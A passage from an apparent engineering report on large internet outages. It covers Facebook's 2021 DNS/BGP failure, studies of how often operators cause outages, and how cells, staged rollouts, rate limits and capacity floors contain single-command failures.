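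This rule makes sense when one facility has a problem. Facebook used the same name-server addresses at many facilities, which is called anycast. *Operation of Anycast Services* (Abley and Lindqvist, 2006) explains that routers deliver each query to one of the available locations. Suppose a digger cuts the cables between one small facility and the backbone. If that facility's name server keeps answering, it may direct users to a facility that cannot load their messages. If it withdraws instead, routers send their queries to the next facility, which can direct them to a working one.

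Returning an error would be less effective, because a resolver that receives one tries another of the domain's name-server addresses, and with anycast that address probably leads to the same broken facility (Petach, 2021, *DNS pulling BGP routes?*). In the same discussion, on the mailing list of the network operators' group NANOG, Mauch (2021) called tying announcements to a service's health "quite common". Abley and Lindqvist had described it as desirable 15 years earlier. Herrin (2021) put the chance that a lost connection means a local fault at 99 in 100. That figure is a rule of thumb, but it explains why operators like the practice.

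On 4 October the fault was global, but a name server could not distinguish a dead backbone from a cut cable at its own facility. Bjørn Mork, another engineer in the discussion, wrote that the servers can detect only that they have lost contact with the network, "So they all make the same stupid decision."

Facebook's many facilities protected it against faults that affect one location at a time, but not against this failure, because every facility ran the same test and that test depended on the same backbone. Petach observed that putting each name server's address on a different continent would not have helped either.

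Amazon chose a different rule for Route 53, its DNS service. If every server that could handle a request fails its health check, Route 53 treats them all as healthy and returns an answer, according to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems*. It does this because the checks may be wrong and the servers may still work. Facebook's name servers would have needed some way to compare their health check results while the backbone was down to follow the same rule.

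Another option is to lower the preference of a failing facility's route instead of withdrawing it. Traffic then goes to a healthy facility if there is one, but if every facility fails its health check, they all remain reachable. Saku Ytti, a network engineer, recommended this in an August 2025 discussion, warning that operators who withdraw routes will eventually withdraw all of them by mistake. In reply, Matt (2025) added that a health check should never depend on a single outside signal. But Ytti limited the advice to routes inside one network, whose owner can make every router follow the preference. Facebook's name servers had to be reachable from networks that other companies control.

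### Was it a DNS outage?

Beecher (2021) argued in the NANOG discussion that the DNS failure was a result of the outage rather than its cause. Even if DNS had kept working, it would only have given users the addresses of servers they could not reach. Many people first saw the outage as a DNS failure because their browsers could not find facebook.com.

Outside measurements support Beecher's account. ThousandEyes' *facebook outage analysis* reports connection errors around the world before DNS failed and for some time after it came back. If DNS had been the only problem, the services should have recovered as soon as resolvers could find them again.

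Martinho and Strickx's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* is the best contemporary record of the routing. They worked at Cloudflare, whose public resolver, 1.1.1.1, was among those that could no longer resolve Facebook's domain names. At first they suspected a fault in their own resolver.

| Time (UTC) | What outsiders observed |
|---|---|
| About 15:40 | A burst of routing changes from Facebook |
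| About 15:50 | Cloudflare's resolver stops finding facebook.com |
| 15:58 | Cloudflare notices that the routes to Facebook's name servers are gone |
| About 21:00 | Facebook's network starts sending routing changes again |
| 21:20 | Cloudflare's resolver finds facebook.com again |
| About 22:45 | ThousandEyes' end time for the outage |

Martinho and Strickx also found that some of Facebook's other addresses still had BGP routes, but these were of little use without DNS.

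Published durations of the outage differ because people timed different things. On the Outages mailing list, Woodcock (2021), in *facebook outage*, put the loss of DNS at about five and a quarter hours. Cloudflare's times give five and a half hours. ThousandEyes counted just over seven hours, including the recovery of the services themselves. Facebook itself reported approximately six hours.

DNS still mattered, because its failure hampered the repair and sent a flood of queries to other companies.

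### The flood of queries

People kept reloading pages and restarting apps, and many apps retried automatically. Martinho and Strickx estimated that resolvers worldwide were handling 30 times as many queries as usual.

The lack of any reply from Facebook's unreachable name servers made this worse. When a domain does not exist, a name server replies that it doesn't, and resolvers cache that answer for a while. The ISP Column (2021) explains that a resolver that gets no reply tries each of the domain's name-server addresses before it reports a failure. The DNS standard in force at the time let resolvers cache such failures but did not require it, so many probably tried every address again at the next request.

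Queries for three Facebook domains rose from about 7,000 to more than 900,000 a second at Verisign's .com and .net servers, which tell resolvers where to find a domain's name servers. The rate kept climbing throughout the outage, and Verisign could not explain why, since all the stored answers should have expired within the first five minutes. Verisign's servers handled the load, and Cloudflare's resolver still answered the vast majority of queries within 10 milliseconds.

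Verisign's engineers proposed requiring resolvers to remember failures. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, cited the Facebook surge in its final draft of the proposal. The proposal became a proposed standard in December 2023 as *Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures* (Wessels, Carroll and Thomas, 2023).

The outage also slowed other websites that load Facebook's "like" buttons, comments or advertisements. Cloudflare's *What happened on the Internet during the Facebook outage* (2021) reported that pages on about 400 domains with these features took 1.5 times as long to load.

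In many countries people use WhatsApp instead of text messages, and the outage cut off families, schools and businesses that relied on it. Communications of the ACM reported that a mattress company lost a day of advertising during a week-long sale, and repeated an estimate that Facebook itself lost about $60 million.

### Locked out

Facebook's engineers would normally have reconnected the routers remotely, but that required the network that was down. Large networks often have an out-of-band connection, a separate route to the equipment for use when the main one fails. Facebook's was down too, and the company did not explain why.

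The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that Facebook ran its email and staff tools on the same domains that had disappeared. A source who had spoken to someone working on the recovery told the site that most employees were working remotely and could not reverse the change, while people inside Facebook's buildings had physical access but could not use the internal tools.

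Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had chosen hardware and routers that are difficult to modify even with physical access. The engineers needed extra time to activate the secure procedures for getting in and working on the machines before they could confirm the problem and restore the backbone.

The well-known story that employees' badges stopped working comes from Sheera Frenkel, a New York Times reporter who heard it from Facebook employees. It may well be true, but she was describing Facebook's buildings in general. Facebook did not mention badges, so outsiders cannot tell whether badge failures delayed the engineers at the data centres.

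The same-day reports also got the order of events wrong. By Facebook's account, the loss of the backbone led to the BGP withdrawals. The source quoted by Krebs on Security instead blamed a routine BGP update, which was a natural reading from outside because the withdrawals were the first visible sign of the outage.

### Turning Facebook back on

Once the backbone was working, the engineers could not let everyone back in at once because the rush of users might have crashed the services again.

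Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts because they had so little to process. Facebook also feared that an abrupt return to normal could endanger "everything from electrical systems to caches", the fast stores of frequently used data that reduce the number of requests databases must handle.

The engineers raised the load gradually and had no further systemwide failures. Nearly an hour and a half passed between the time Cloudflare's resolver could find facebook.com again and the time ThousandEyes gave for the end of the outage. Facebook did not publish the order in which it restarted its services, or say how much of that time it spent deliberately waiting.

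Facebook credited the smooth restart to its "storm" drills, in which staff deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to see how the remaining systems perform. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in late October 2021, traces its disaster-recovery programme to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026).

The drills had given the engineers practice in returning traffic to a system that had been offline. Facebook had practised more than GitLab or Amazon, but like them it had not prepared for the failure that happened, because it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone. When one region fails, staff can send its users to another, but they could not do this once the backbone no longer connected the regions. A regional drill also leaves the rest of the network running, so engineers may never discover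 that their repair tools need that network.

Facebook promised to look for ways to simulate such an event. According to Lopreiato and colleagues, Meta now tracks which systems depend on which, looking for loops that would block a recovery, and requires teams to practise with emergency tools.

Engineers used those tools in a later incident, which Meta appears to date to March 2025. A bug caused the software that runs programs in a data centre to stop them, including one that the software itself needed. Engineers could not reverse the change in the normal way because the system for doing so had also stopped, so they started a temporary copy with the emergency tools and recovered from there. Meta had been introducing the change in stages, so it affected only one data centre, and staff sent users to others. No operator had ordered the shutdown, but as in 2021, the failure disabled a system that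 engineers needed to repair it. This time most users noticed only a short outage.

### Security against speed

Janardhan acknowledged that Facebook's protection against intruders had slowed the recovery, but wrote that "a tradeoff like this is worth it". The protection makes Facebook more secure every day and slows recovery only in events like this one, which Janardhan hoped would be rare.

This argument is reasonable for the locks and the tamper-resistant routers. A company that stores the private messages of billions of people has good reason to make its data centres hard to enter, because an easier way in for engineers could also help an attacker.

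Security justifies only part of the delay. The diagnostic tools stopped working when DNS did, and the emergency network failed along with the main one, but neither weakness made anyone safer. Facebook could probably have fixed both without weakening its defences. It never said how long each obstacle held up the engineers, so it is impossible to work out how much of the outage was due to security measures.

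Johnny Young, a cybersecurity expert formerly at IBM, said in Communications of the ACM that if Facebook's account was accurate, a hacker who got into the network could have taken all of it down with a single router command.

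## How often do operator actions cause large outages?

GitLab, Amazon and Facebook each had a large outage after a single command, but we can't tell from three famous cases how common such outages are. Published figures for the share of outages attributed to operators range from 15% to 92%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Some count triggers, the events that set off outages, while others count root causes, the underlying faults that made the outages possible. Researchers who run surveys often ask whether human error contributed, and some engineers record only whether a planned change was in progress at the time.

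The same outage can look very different under each measure. In November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden defect in Windows that affected only the configuration its email service used. The defect took effect when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak.

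| Measure | Amazon S3, February 2017 | Microsoft 365, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A command to remove servers | Maintenance, moved traffic and peak demand together |
| Root cause | A tool that could remove too much capacity too quickly | A defect in Windows |
| Human error | One wrong input | None reported |
| Planned change in progress | Yes | Yes |

A researcher counting planned changes would include both outages, while one counting human errors would include only Amazon's.

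### Early studies

In 1986 the computer scientist Jim Gray found that operator error accounted for 42% of failures in the fault-tolerant computers that Tandem sold, and software for 25%. In his 1989 figures, software accounted for 55% and operations for 15%, according to Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson's *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003).

Oppenheimer and colleagues studied failures that users could notice at three unnamed internet services: 61 from twelve months at a web portal, 56 from three months at a content-hosting service, and 21 from six months at a service whose users mostly read data. They treated operators as one component of the system and attributed each failure to the first component that went wrong. By that definition, operator error was the leading cause at the portal and the hosting service, in proportions close to those Gray reported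 in 1986. At the third service, network problems caused 76% of failures.

Hardware and software faults still outnumbered operator errors when Oppenheimer and colleagues counted all component failures at the first two services, including those that users never noticed. Spare machines usually hid the hardware and software faults but gave less protection against operators, who tended to change files that affected all or much of the service. Operator error therefore accounts for a larger share of visible outages than of all failures.

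At each service, more than half of the operator errors that led to failures were misconfigurations, and most operator errors happened during normal maintenance. In one case similar to the outages of 2017, an operator at the portal accidentally shut down three of the six front-end servers for one group of users by sending the same command to each server separately. Somebody had to travel to the site to restart them, and for 37 minutes those users had half the normal performance on some services.

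Another case shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as an operator error. The disk that held the hosting service's records of problems failed one night. The tape backups had not run for a year and a half, which left one copy on a second machine. Later that night an operator who didn't know about the disk failure wiped that machine. Oppenheimer and colleagues counted both the wipe and the neglected backups as operator errors, "but arguably understandable ones". A researcher with a stricter definition might have counted only the backups, since the operator who wiped the machine did what they intended and had no reason to think it dangerous.

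### Google's figures

Google has published three figures that look like repeated measurements of the same thing:

| Sample | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 103 network postmortems from two years, published in 2016 | A management operation was in progress where the failure occurred | Nearly 70 failures, about two thirds |
| Thousands of postmortems, 2010–2017 | The trigger was a new program version or configuration | 68% |
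| Cluster-network outages since 2018, published in 2024 | The outage resulted from a management operation | At least 58% |

The first figure, from Govindan and colleagues, is the loosest because an operation can be in progress without causing the failure. Requiring the operation to be on the same piece of equipment as the failure makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. For instance, if a link broke during maintenance that should have been safe, the researchers attributed the failure to the equipment.

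They also sorted the failures into 19 root-cause categories of 2 to 13 failures each, including "incorrectly executed management process". So incorrect execution was a root cause in at most 13 of the 103 failures, although an operation was in progress during about two thirds of them. People's mistakes could also appear in other categories, such as routing misconfigurations and flawed risk assessments.

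Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* separates the triggers of outages from their root causes. Binary pushes, which install new versions of programs, triggered 37% of outages, and configuration pushes triggered 31%. Changes in user behaviour came next at 9%, and hardware triggered 2%. Software was the most common root cause at 41.35%, followed by failures in the development process at 20.23% and complex system behaviour at 16.90%. A push can install software that contains a bug, so the same outage can have a push as its trigger and software as its root cause. Google did not list operator error among its top five root causes or its top eight triggers.

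The third figure, from Liu and colleagues, comes closest to measuring cause. They define an outage as packet loss or delay beyond set limits, which test machines detect by constantly sending each other messages. But they don't say how many outages the 58% represents. The figure also covers years when Google was introducing CAPA, its system for regulating these operations, so the share may have changed over that period.

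All three figures include automated changes. Liu and colleagues define a management operation by its effect on the network, so it counts whether an engineer types the command or a program issues it. In one incident, operators unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic. In another, one program changed the settings for two systems, and an unrelated program later installed the new settings on only one of them, which eventually caused congestion.

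Human error and automated action are often hard to separate. In a third incident, programs issued every harmful command, but the first error was a person's mistake in a floor plan, which directed new server racks to the wrong data centre. One program responded by deleting existing switches from Google's model of the network so that it could add them back in new locations. Before it had finished, a second program detected the deletion and took a large number of working switches out of service.

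### Number and size

Operators' share of outages can differ from their share of the damage. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite a study by Kuhn of two years of failures in the US telephone network. Human error caused more than half of the incidents but only about 30% of customer minutes (the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the failure).

Liu and colleagues tracked serious cluster-network incidents triggered by management operations at Google from 2018 to 2022. A single outage in 2019 accounted for 73% of the incidents' total duration. It began with a change that engineers had meant for one job scheduler. When one outage makes up so much of the total, a company could halve its number of operator-triggered outages and hardly reduce the time its users lose.

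### The Uptime Institute's 92%

The newest industry figures come from the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, reports the institute's survey of more than 450 data-centre operators in February and March 2026. The survey asked how much human error had contributed to any significant, serious or severe outage at their organisation in the past three years. Of 220 respondents, 92% said it had contributed at least in a minor way, and about three in ten called it a major contributor.

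The 92% is a share of respondents, and an organisation that had five outages could answer yes if human error contributed to only one. Donnellan and colleagues write that human error contributes to nine out of ten outages, but their question cannot establish that.

Uptime also asked how human error had most commonly contributed to outages, allowing up to three answers. Of 199 respondents, 59% named staff failing to follow procedures and 36% named incorrect procedures. The engineer in Amazon's S3 outage followed a playbook but entered one input incorrectly, an error that does not clearly belong in either category.

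Much of Uptime's data also concerns physical failures. In its separate 2025 survey, 45% of 96 respondents named power as the main cause of their data centre's latest impactful outage, so a "human error" may be a botched generator test. The network figures are more relevant here. Of 122 respondents who had suffered major network outages, 41% named configuration or change management failures as a common cause.

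Uptime rates the accuracy of its surveys as "fair/good" and notes that answers vary with the respondent's role. It generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because a bad update may result from a software defect, a wrong change or a failed test.

The label "configuration error" is also imprecise. Donnellan and colleagues use it in their list of major outages in 2025 for the DynamoDB outage, which no operator's command started.

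### The outages of November 2026

Seven organisations had well-publicised outages within a week in November 2026, and conspiracy theories spread on social media. The Associated Press covered the outages in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11–12 November | A Windows defect, exposed partly by planned maintenance |
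| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | Incompatible routers, made worse by a circuit change |
| United Airlines | 16 November | A system outage, with no further explanation |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | A "technical issue" |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Security patching |

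The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. This doesn't prove that the outages were independent, but a cluster like this can occur without a common cause. Uptime recorded 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, or about 2.3 a week. If outages occurred independently at that rate, roughly 1% of weeks would have seven or more, or about one week every two years. This estimate is rough because Uptime and the Associated Press chose their outages by different criteria.

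The NSA's outage is the only one of the seven that an official attributed to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after engineers patched flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites. AI had recently helped find those flaws. The NSA said its network went down during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents.

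The stated cause of an outage can change, as it did for the FAA's. The day after the outage, Boggs reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (2026) that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. By the end of the month, the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, was blaming two incompatible types of router. L3Harris said that replacing a copper circuit with fibre had made the problem worse and that the network was flooded with messages, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). A researcher might have recorded a hardware failure from the first account, but the second suggests a design fault that a planned change aggravated.

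The explanations for four of the seven outages (Microsoft, the FAA, Apple and the NSA) involve planned changes. None of the organisations reported a mistyped command, though United and Marriott revealed too little to rule one out.

### What postmortems leave out

Postmortems cannot show how often a wrong command leads to an outage, because companies usually write them after something has gone badly wrong. If an engineer removes two servers too many and nobody notices, the error probably leaves no record. Govindan and colleagues warn against even estimating what fraction of Google's management operations fail, because their count of operations omits some automated ones and their postmortems cover only new kinds of failure.

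That second omission could cause the 2016 study to undercount ordinary slips in particular. Google wrote no new postmortem when a known failure recurred, because there was nothing new to learn. If five engineers made the same typing error and caused five similar outages, the study would include only one.

Public records are even more selective. Uptime's database of public outages over-represents large consumer services and countries with open media, and some entries have no known cause. Complete internal records can also mislead. Oppenheimer and colleagues had hoped to run a few database queries, but operators often entered a root cause that contradicted their own description of events, so the researchers had to read every description.

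### How many begin with one wrong command?

There is good evidence that planned changes are a leading trigger of large outages, though much of it comes from Google. The older study of three services supports this, since most of the operator errors in it happened during routine maintenance. But planned changes include every software release and configuration update, and many of these do exactly what the operator wanted until they expose a bug.

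Outages that begin with a single mistyped or misdirected command are probably a small part of this total. Incorrect execution was a root cause in at most 13 of the 103 failures in Google's 2016 study, and that category includes errors other than wrong commands. Google has also estimated that Zero Touch Prod, its programme to replace manual changes with automated or pre-checked ones, could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it examined. That estimate isn't a count of wrong commands either, and both figures come from a company that automates more than most.

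A proper count would need a record of the command that started each outage and what the operator intended it to do. Of GitLab, Amazon and Facebook, only GitLab described both.

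## Why can one command affect a whole system?

Wrong commands probably start only a small share of large outages, but a single one can affect machines that engineers have deliberately kept apart. Companies run spare copies of important systems in separate rooms, buildings or regions so that one broken part doesn't stop the service. A command can still reach several copies if it matches more machines than the operator intended, goes through a controller that the copies share, changes configuration that spreads to them, or runs on each copy in turn.

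### A selector that matches too much

Operators of large data centres usually choose a command's targets with a selector, a description such as "every content server in rack 12", and software looks up the machines that match. A selector for ten thousand machines can be shorter than one for ten, because leaving out "in rack 12" selects every content server.

Google's automation once erased the disks of every machine in its content delivery network, which keeps copies of popular material close to users. An engineer had tried to send only one rack for erasure, but a bug in the query selected every machine, according to *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, Perot and Schulman's slides about their work at Google. Users' requests slowed, Google's internal network became congested, and staff spent two days cleaning up by hand. The service probably slowed rather than stopped because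 other servers still held the originals.

A selector can also match the wrong machines when nobody has edited it. Google had a script that sent retired switches to be decommissioned. After the data it read changed, the script matched all the switches that were then balancing the traffic entering Google's data centres. The switches kept working only because the decommissioning had not taken effect on them, which Perot and Schulman attribute to luck. Anyone who ran the script that day could have typed the same command that had worked before, so checking its text would not have revealed the problem. A useful check has to examine the list of machines that the selector returns.

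Liu and colleagues describe a near miss in which CAPA made such a check. A bug produced a plan to retire the switches in several blocks of racks instead of one. CAPA rejected the plan because some of those switches were still carrying traffic.

### Copies that share a controller

On 2 June 2019, the software that controlled Google's network stopped running in several places at once, and four cloud regions in North and South America were unreachable for hours. This was the long 2019 outage in the CAPA study.

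Google staff have explained it three times. Google Cloud (2019) published an incident report four days later. Sachto and Walcer (2022), in *Anatomy of an Incident*, used the outage as a worked example of incident response, and Liu and colleagues returned to it in 2024. The three accounts seem at first to describe different events:

| Account | What started the outage | Why it spread |
|---|---|---|
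| Google Cloud | Maintenance at one location | Two wrong settings and a bug in the maintenance software |
| Sachto and Walcer | A tiny code change that mislabelled a type of item, followed by planned maintenance | The label conflicted with the rules for scheduling programs |
| Liu and colleagues | A reconfiguration meant for one job scheduler | One job controller managed several network-control domains |

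According to the incident report, Google's network-control programs ran under schedulers, which decide what runs on which machine. Each location had several schedulers so that losing one would not matter. At 11:45 Pacific time, automation began maintenance at one location and listed the groups of programs to stop there. Some of those groups also contained network-control programs in other locations, and the automation stopped them too. The two wrong settings had made the programs and their schedulers eligible to be stopped, and the bug let the automation act on several groups at once, even in different locations.

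The groups that spanned locations are almost certainly what Liu and colleagues mean by one controller managing several domains. Sachto and Walcer's mislabelled item is probably one of the two wrong settings, though this is an inference. The "reconfiguration" is less clear, but it may be the maintenance itself, since stopping programs changes what a scheduler has to run. Liu and colleagues describe cascading failures, whereas the incident report describes software working through a list. The report is the better guide to the order of events because it gives times, but Google wrote it early in its investigation, and the later paper explains the design flaw more clearly. Google had put the control programs, their servers and the switches into separate failure domains, but had left out the scheduler that could stop them all.

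The outage was only partly a case of faithfully executed commands. The schedulers carried out valid instructions to stop programs, but the maintenance software had turned work at one location into instructions for many locations.

Google had designed the network to run for a while without its control programs, and it did for a few minutes. Then the affected locations lost the routes between them, and the remaining links became congested. As at Facebook two years later, the engineers' tools depended on the network they were trying to repair. The engineers identified the cause by 13:01, but they had to rebuild the configuration that the stopped programs had lost, and full service did not return until 16:10.

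Adding a spare controller doesn't help if it follows the same faulty rule. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the only mains supply in use at a Google data centre serving the London region. Staff had disconnected a second supply for repairs, but its sensors were on the utility's side of the open circuit breaker, so they still detected voltage. According to Google Cloud (2026), the main and standby controllers ran identical logic on those shared sensors, so neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Nobody had given a wrong command. Facebook's name servers had the same weakness in 2021, when they all ran the same test and withdrew their routes.

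### Configuration that spreads in seconds

Companies often release new programs slowly but let the data those programs read travel at full speed. This difference caused a worldwide Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces the central passage of Google's report.

The outage began in Service Control, which checks requests against policies such as quotas, the caps on how much a customer may use. Google had released new code for it region by region. The faulty part of that code ran only when a particular kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout, so the fault reached every region without causing symptoms. Then a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply globally, so the database copied the change to every region within seconds. Around the world, Service Control crashed on the blank fields, restarted and crashed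 again. In a part of its report that Ventrata (2025) copied onto its status page, Google wrote that a feature flag, which turns on new code gradually, would have exposed the problem in staging.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. It scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the traits to consider. Cloudflare rebuilt this file with a database query every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

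That morning, engineers were gradually changing permissions in the database. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change made more tables visible and that the query did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file grew past a limit of 200 traits, and the software that routes traffic crashed. Cloudflare's numbers are not quite consistent, because it was using about 60 traits and says the file doubled in size, which would give about 120, below the limit.

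The gradual change in the database made the outage harder to understand. The query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. At first, the engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, three hours after the first errors.

Neither outage began with a mistyped command. Cloudflare's database made the permission change as its engineers specified, and an old query then matched too much, much like Google's script for retired switches. In both cases, an ordinary bug made software crash on data it should have rejected. Fast distribution turned the bug into a global outage, and would do the same with an operator's typing error in a file that every machine reads. Google had staged the code but not the policy data, and Cloudflare had staged the permissions but not the file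 that depended on them.

### A procedure that visits every copy

Redundancy works well against independent failures. Suppose a data centre has four routers, each broken 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, and any one of them can keep it connected. All four will be broken at once 0.01⁴ of the time, or about a third of a second a year. But a work order that lists all four routers affects all four whenever someone carries it out.

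*Redundancy does not survive the procedure* (2026), a blog post by Everywan, which sells recovery planning, applies this argument to a Google outage in Iowa on 1 September 2026. The post relied on Google's preliminary report, which mentioned a "procedural error" without explaining it. Google Cloud's final report explains the error and supports the argument.

A technician was upgrading the routers that connected part of a data centre to the rest of the network. Google had put redundant routers in separate rooms and planned to upgrade them one at a time over several days, moving traffic away before each step and checking the network afterwards. But people were coordinating this upgrade by hand, and the technician received the complete list of replacements with no instruction to do one router at a time, then unplugged every fibre path within 13 minutes. The new optical parts were incompatible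 with those at the other ends of the cables, so each link stayed down after its upgrade.

This is close to faithful execution by a person, because the technician did the work on a list that was wrong. But the technician also broke a standing rule to stop if an unplugged fibre still carried light, a sign that it was in use. Google's monitoring detected the loss immediately, but the warnings did not reach the engineer before the last connection had gone. Most links were back after about 70 minutes, and the last services recovered after just over four hours.

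The operator in Oppenheimer and colleagues' study had done the same thing on a smaller scale, shutting down three of six servers one command at a time. Google has also had other maintenance accidents. In February 2024, technicians removing unused cables in its europe-west8 region also unplugged several neighbouring fibres (Google Cloud, 2024). Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) preserves a notice attributing an outage that July to a procedural error in planned hardware maintenance. Liu and colleagues had already conceded that CAPA can make software move traffic off a link before working on it, but cannot stop a person from pulling out the cable.

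### Failure domains and cells

All four mechanisms cross a boundary that was supposed to contain failures, so it is not enough to define failure domains by power supplies and buildings. Liu and colleagues argue that the boundaries of software control should match the physical ones, and that engineers must trace every dependency, including indirect ones. Each of Google's data-centre networks now rejects commands from the others that would change anything, and accepts changes only through CAPA. Outside systems can still read a network's status for monitoring.

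Some traffic, such as BGP announcements, has to cross the boundaries, and a bad route can spread as quickly as a bad file. Google therefore keeps a second set of simple, rarely changed routes that take over when the normal ones disappear.

Better containment would have prevented or reduced only 11% of the outages that Liu and colleagues reviewed. That would be two outages if the total was 19, a number that fits all their published percentages. One of the outages it would have limited, in June 2019, lasted longer than all the others combined, so containment seems to matter a great deal for the worst outages even if it has little effect on how many occur.

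Dividing a system into cells applies the same idea to users. Each cell has its own servers and data, and serves a fixed share of customers. Amazon's plan to divide S3's index more finely after 2017 was a step toward this design.

Take an invented service with a million users, and a fault that reaches every user in the pool where it occurs:

| Arrangement | Users affected |
|---|---|
| One pool | 1,000,000 (100%) |
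| 20 equal cells, fault in one | 50,000 (5%) |
| 20 equal cells, bad change stopped after three | 150,000 (15%) |
| 20 equal cells, one tool commands all of them at once | 1,000,000 (100%) |

The benefit of dividing a system into 20 cells comes from stopping after the first bad result, and from having 19 working cells in the meantime. Cells do not make errors rarer. Engineers who carry out each task once per cell have 20 chances to make a slip, and 20 slips that each affect 5% of users do as much harm in total as one that affects everyone.

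A tool that controls every cell can remove much of that benefit, even if few wrong commands go through it. If a share *q* of wrong commands goes through such a tool, and the rest affect one cell each, the average wrong command reaches 0.05(1 − *q*) + *q* of the users. If *q* is 10%, the average is 14.5%, and the shared tool accounts for more than two thirds of the harm. A company that has divided its service into cells would therefore do well to examine its deployment system, scheduler and administrators' scripts next.

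### Staged rollout

A staged rollout updates the copies of a service at different times. *Google Cloud's approach to change* describes the company's normal process, in which software divides the copies into waves, starting with a few that it updates one after another. The software compares the updated copies, or canaries, with copies that still run the old version, and waits for problems that take time to appear. If a health signal gets worse, it pauses or reverses the rollout. Later waves are larger and move faster, but no new wave starts at night or at the weekend. The whole process typically takes a week.

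Suppose engineers in the invented service change one cell an hour and need three hours to notice a fault. By then they will have changed three cells, affecting 15% of users. If they changed a cell every five minutes, they would finish the rollout in under two hours, before anyone noticed the fault.

Waiting between stages of a rollout helps only if the early copies use the changed part. Google's new quota code would have passed a rollout of any length, because no policy triggered it. Staging also has to cover everything that can alter the service's behaviour. Google Cloud lists configurations and access permissions among the changes it stages, but the policy data of June 2025 evidently went out through a faster process.

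The harm a change causes also depends on where its rollout starts. In October 2026, Google changed how its storage service distributed traffic, which overloaded some of its servers in Iowa. Customers' uploads failed or slowed down for more than twelve hours. Google Cloud said it would test future changes of this kind in smaller regions before applying them to large, busy ones.

### The costs of keeping things apart

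Separate domains need spare capacity to cover for one another. If any one of *n* equal domains may fail and the others must carry its load, 1/*n* of the total capacity must be spare, which is half with two domains and a quarter with four. According to Liu and colleagues, Google mostly uses four where three would be enough. It recovers some of the expense by letting customers send low-priority traffic over the spare links, though some customers complain when maintenance interrupts that traffic.

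A failure can spread to the next domain when there is too little spare capacity. When the London data centre lost power in October 2026, customers and automatic systems moved work to the two neighbouring zones, which ran short of computing power, and some of the moves failed. In August 2026, planned work on fibre links in Oregon cut the capacity between data centres, and software failed to redirect the traffic to other links. Google Cloud (2026) reported more than two hours of disruption across the whole region, although the work had directly affected only some of its connections.

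Separation also makes systems more complicated to build and maintain. Google doesn't allow the software that runs a data-centre network to depend on the company's ordinary storage, load-balancing or login systems, because those systems need the network in order to work. The engineers who work on that software therefore can't use tools that most of their colleagues rely on, and Liu and colleagues call the rule expensive. Google has decided that dividing control further in some parts of the network isn't worth the complexity.

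The divisions can also break down over time. Apigee, a Google product for managing connections between programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to work. The copies were supposed to be in three different zones, but a scheduling error had put two in the London zone that lost power. Some customers had errors for more than seven hours. Google now monitors where the copies are.

Making changes more slowly also delays improvements and repairs. Liu and colleagues warn that strict limits can create a backlog of urgent updates, so operators end up making some changes in parallel anyway. This tradeoff is hardest for security fixes. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare had another outage of about 25 minutes while changing its configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building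 websites. A week-long rollout might have revealed the problem while it was still small, but it would also have left many of those customers exposed for days.

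## How well do rate limits and minimum-capacity floors work?

Rate limits and capacity floors restrict any command that takes machines out of service, including a mistyped one, whereas a staged rollout slows a planned change. AWS added both limits and floors to its server-removal tool after the 2017 S3 outage. The best evidence on how well they work comes from Google, which has used such limits since at least 2009.

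### The rule and a worked example

Suppose a service has *A* working servers and an operator asks to remove *k* of them. The tool allows the removal only if it satisfies both limits:

- Floor: *A* − *k* ≥ *M*, where *M* is the smallest number of servers that may remain.
- Rate limit: *r* + *k* ≤ *R*, where *r* is the number already removed in the current period and *R* is the most that may go in one period.

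Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and needs 700 at busy times. Its owners set the floor at 800, to leave a margin for breakdowns, and the rate limit at 20 servers an hour. An operator means to remove 5 servers but types 500.

A tool that applies the rule strictly refuses the request, and either limit would be enough. But some tools work through a large request in batches, removing as many servers as the limits allow. In that case the two limits have different effects:

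| Limits in place | What the tool does with the request for 500 |
|---|---|
| None | Removes 500 servers at once, leaving too few to carry the load |
| Floor only | Removes 200 at once and stops at 800 |
| Rate limit only | Removes 20 an hour, passing 700 after 15 hours and reaching 500 after 25 |
| Both | Removes 20 an hour and stops at 800 after 10 hours |

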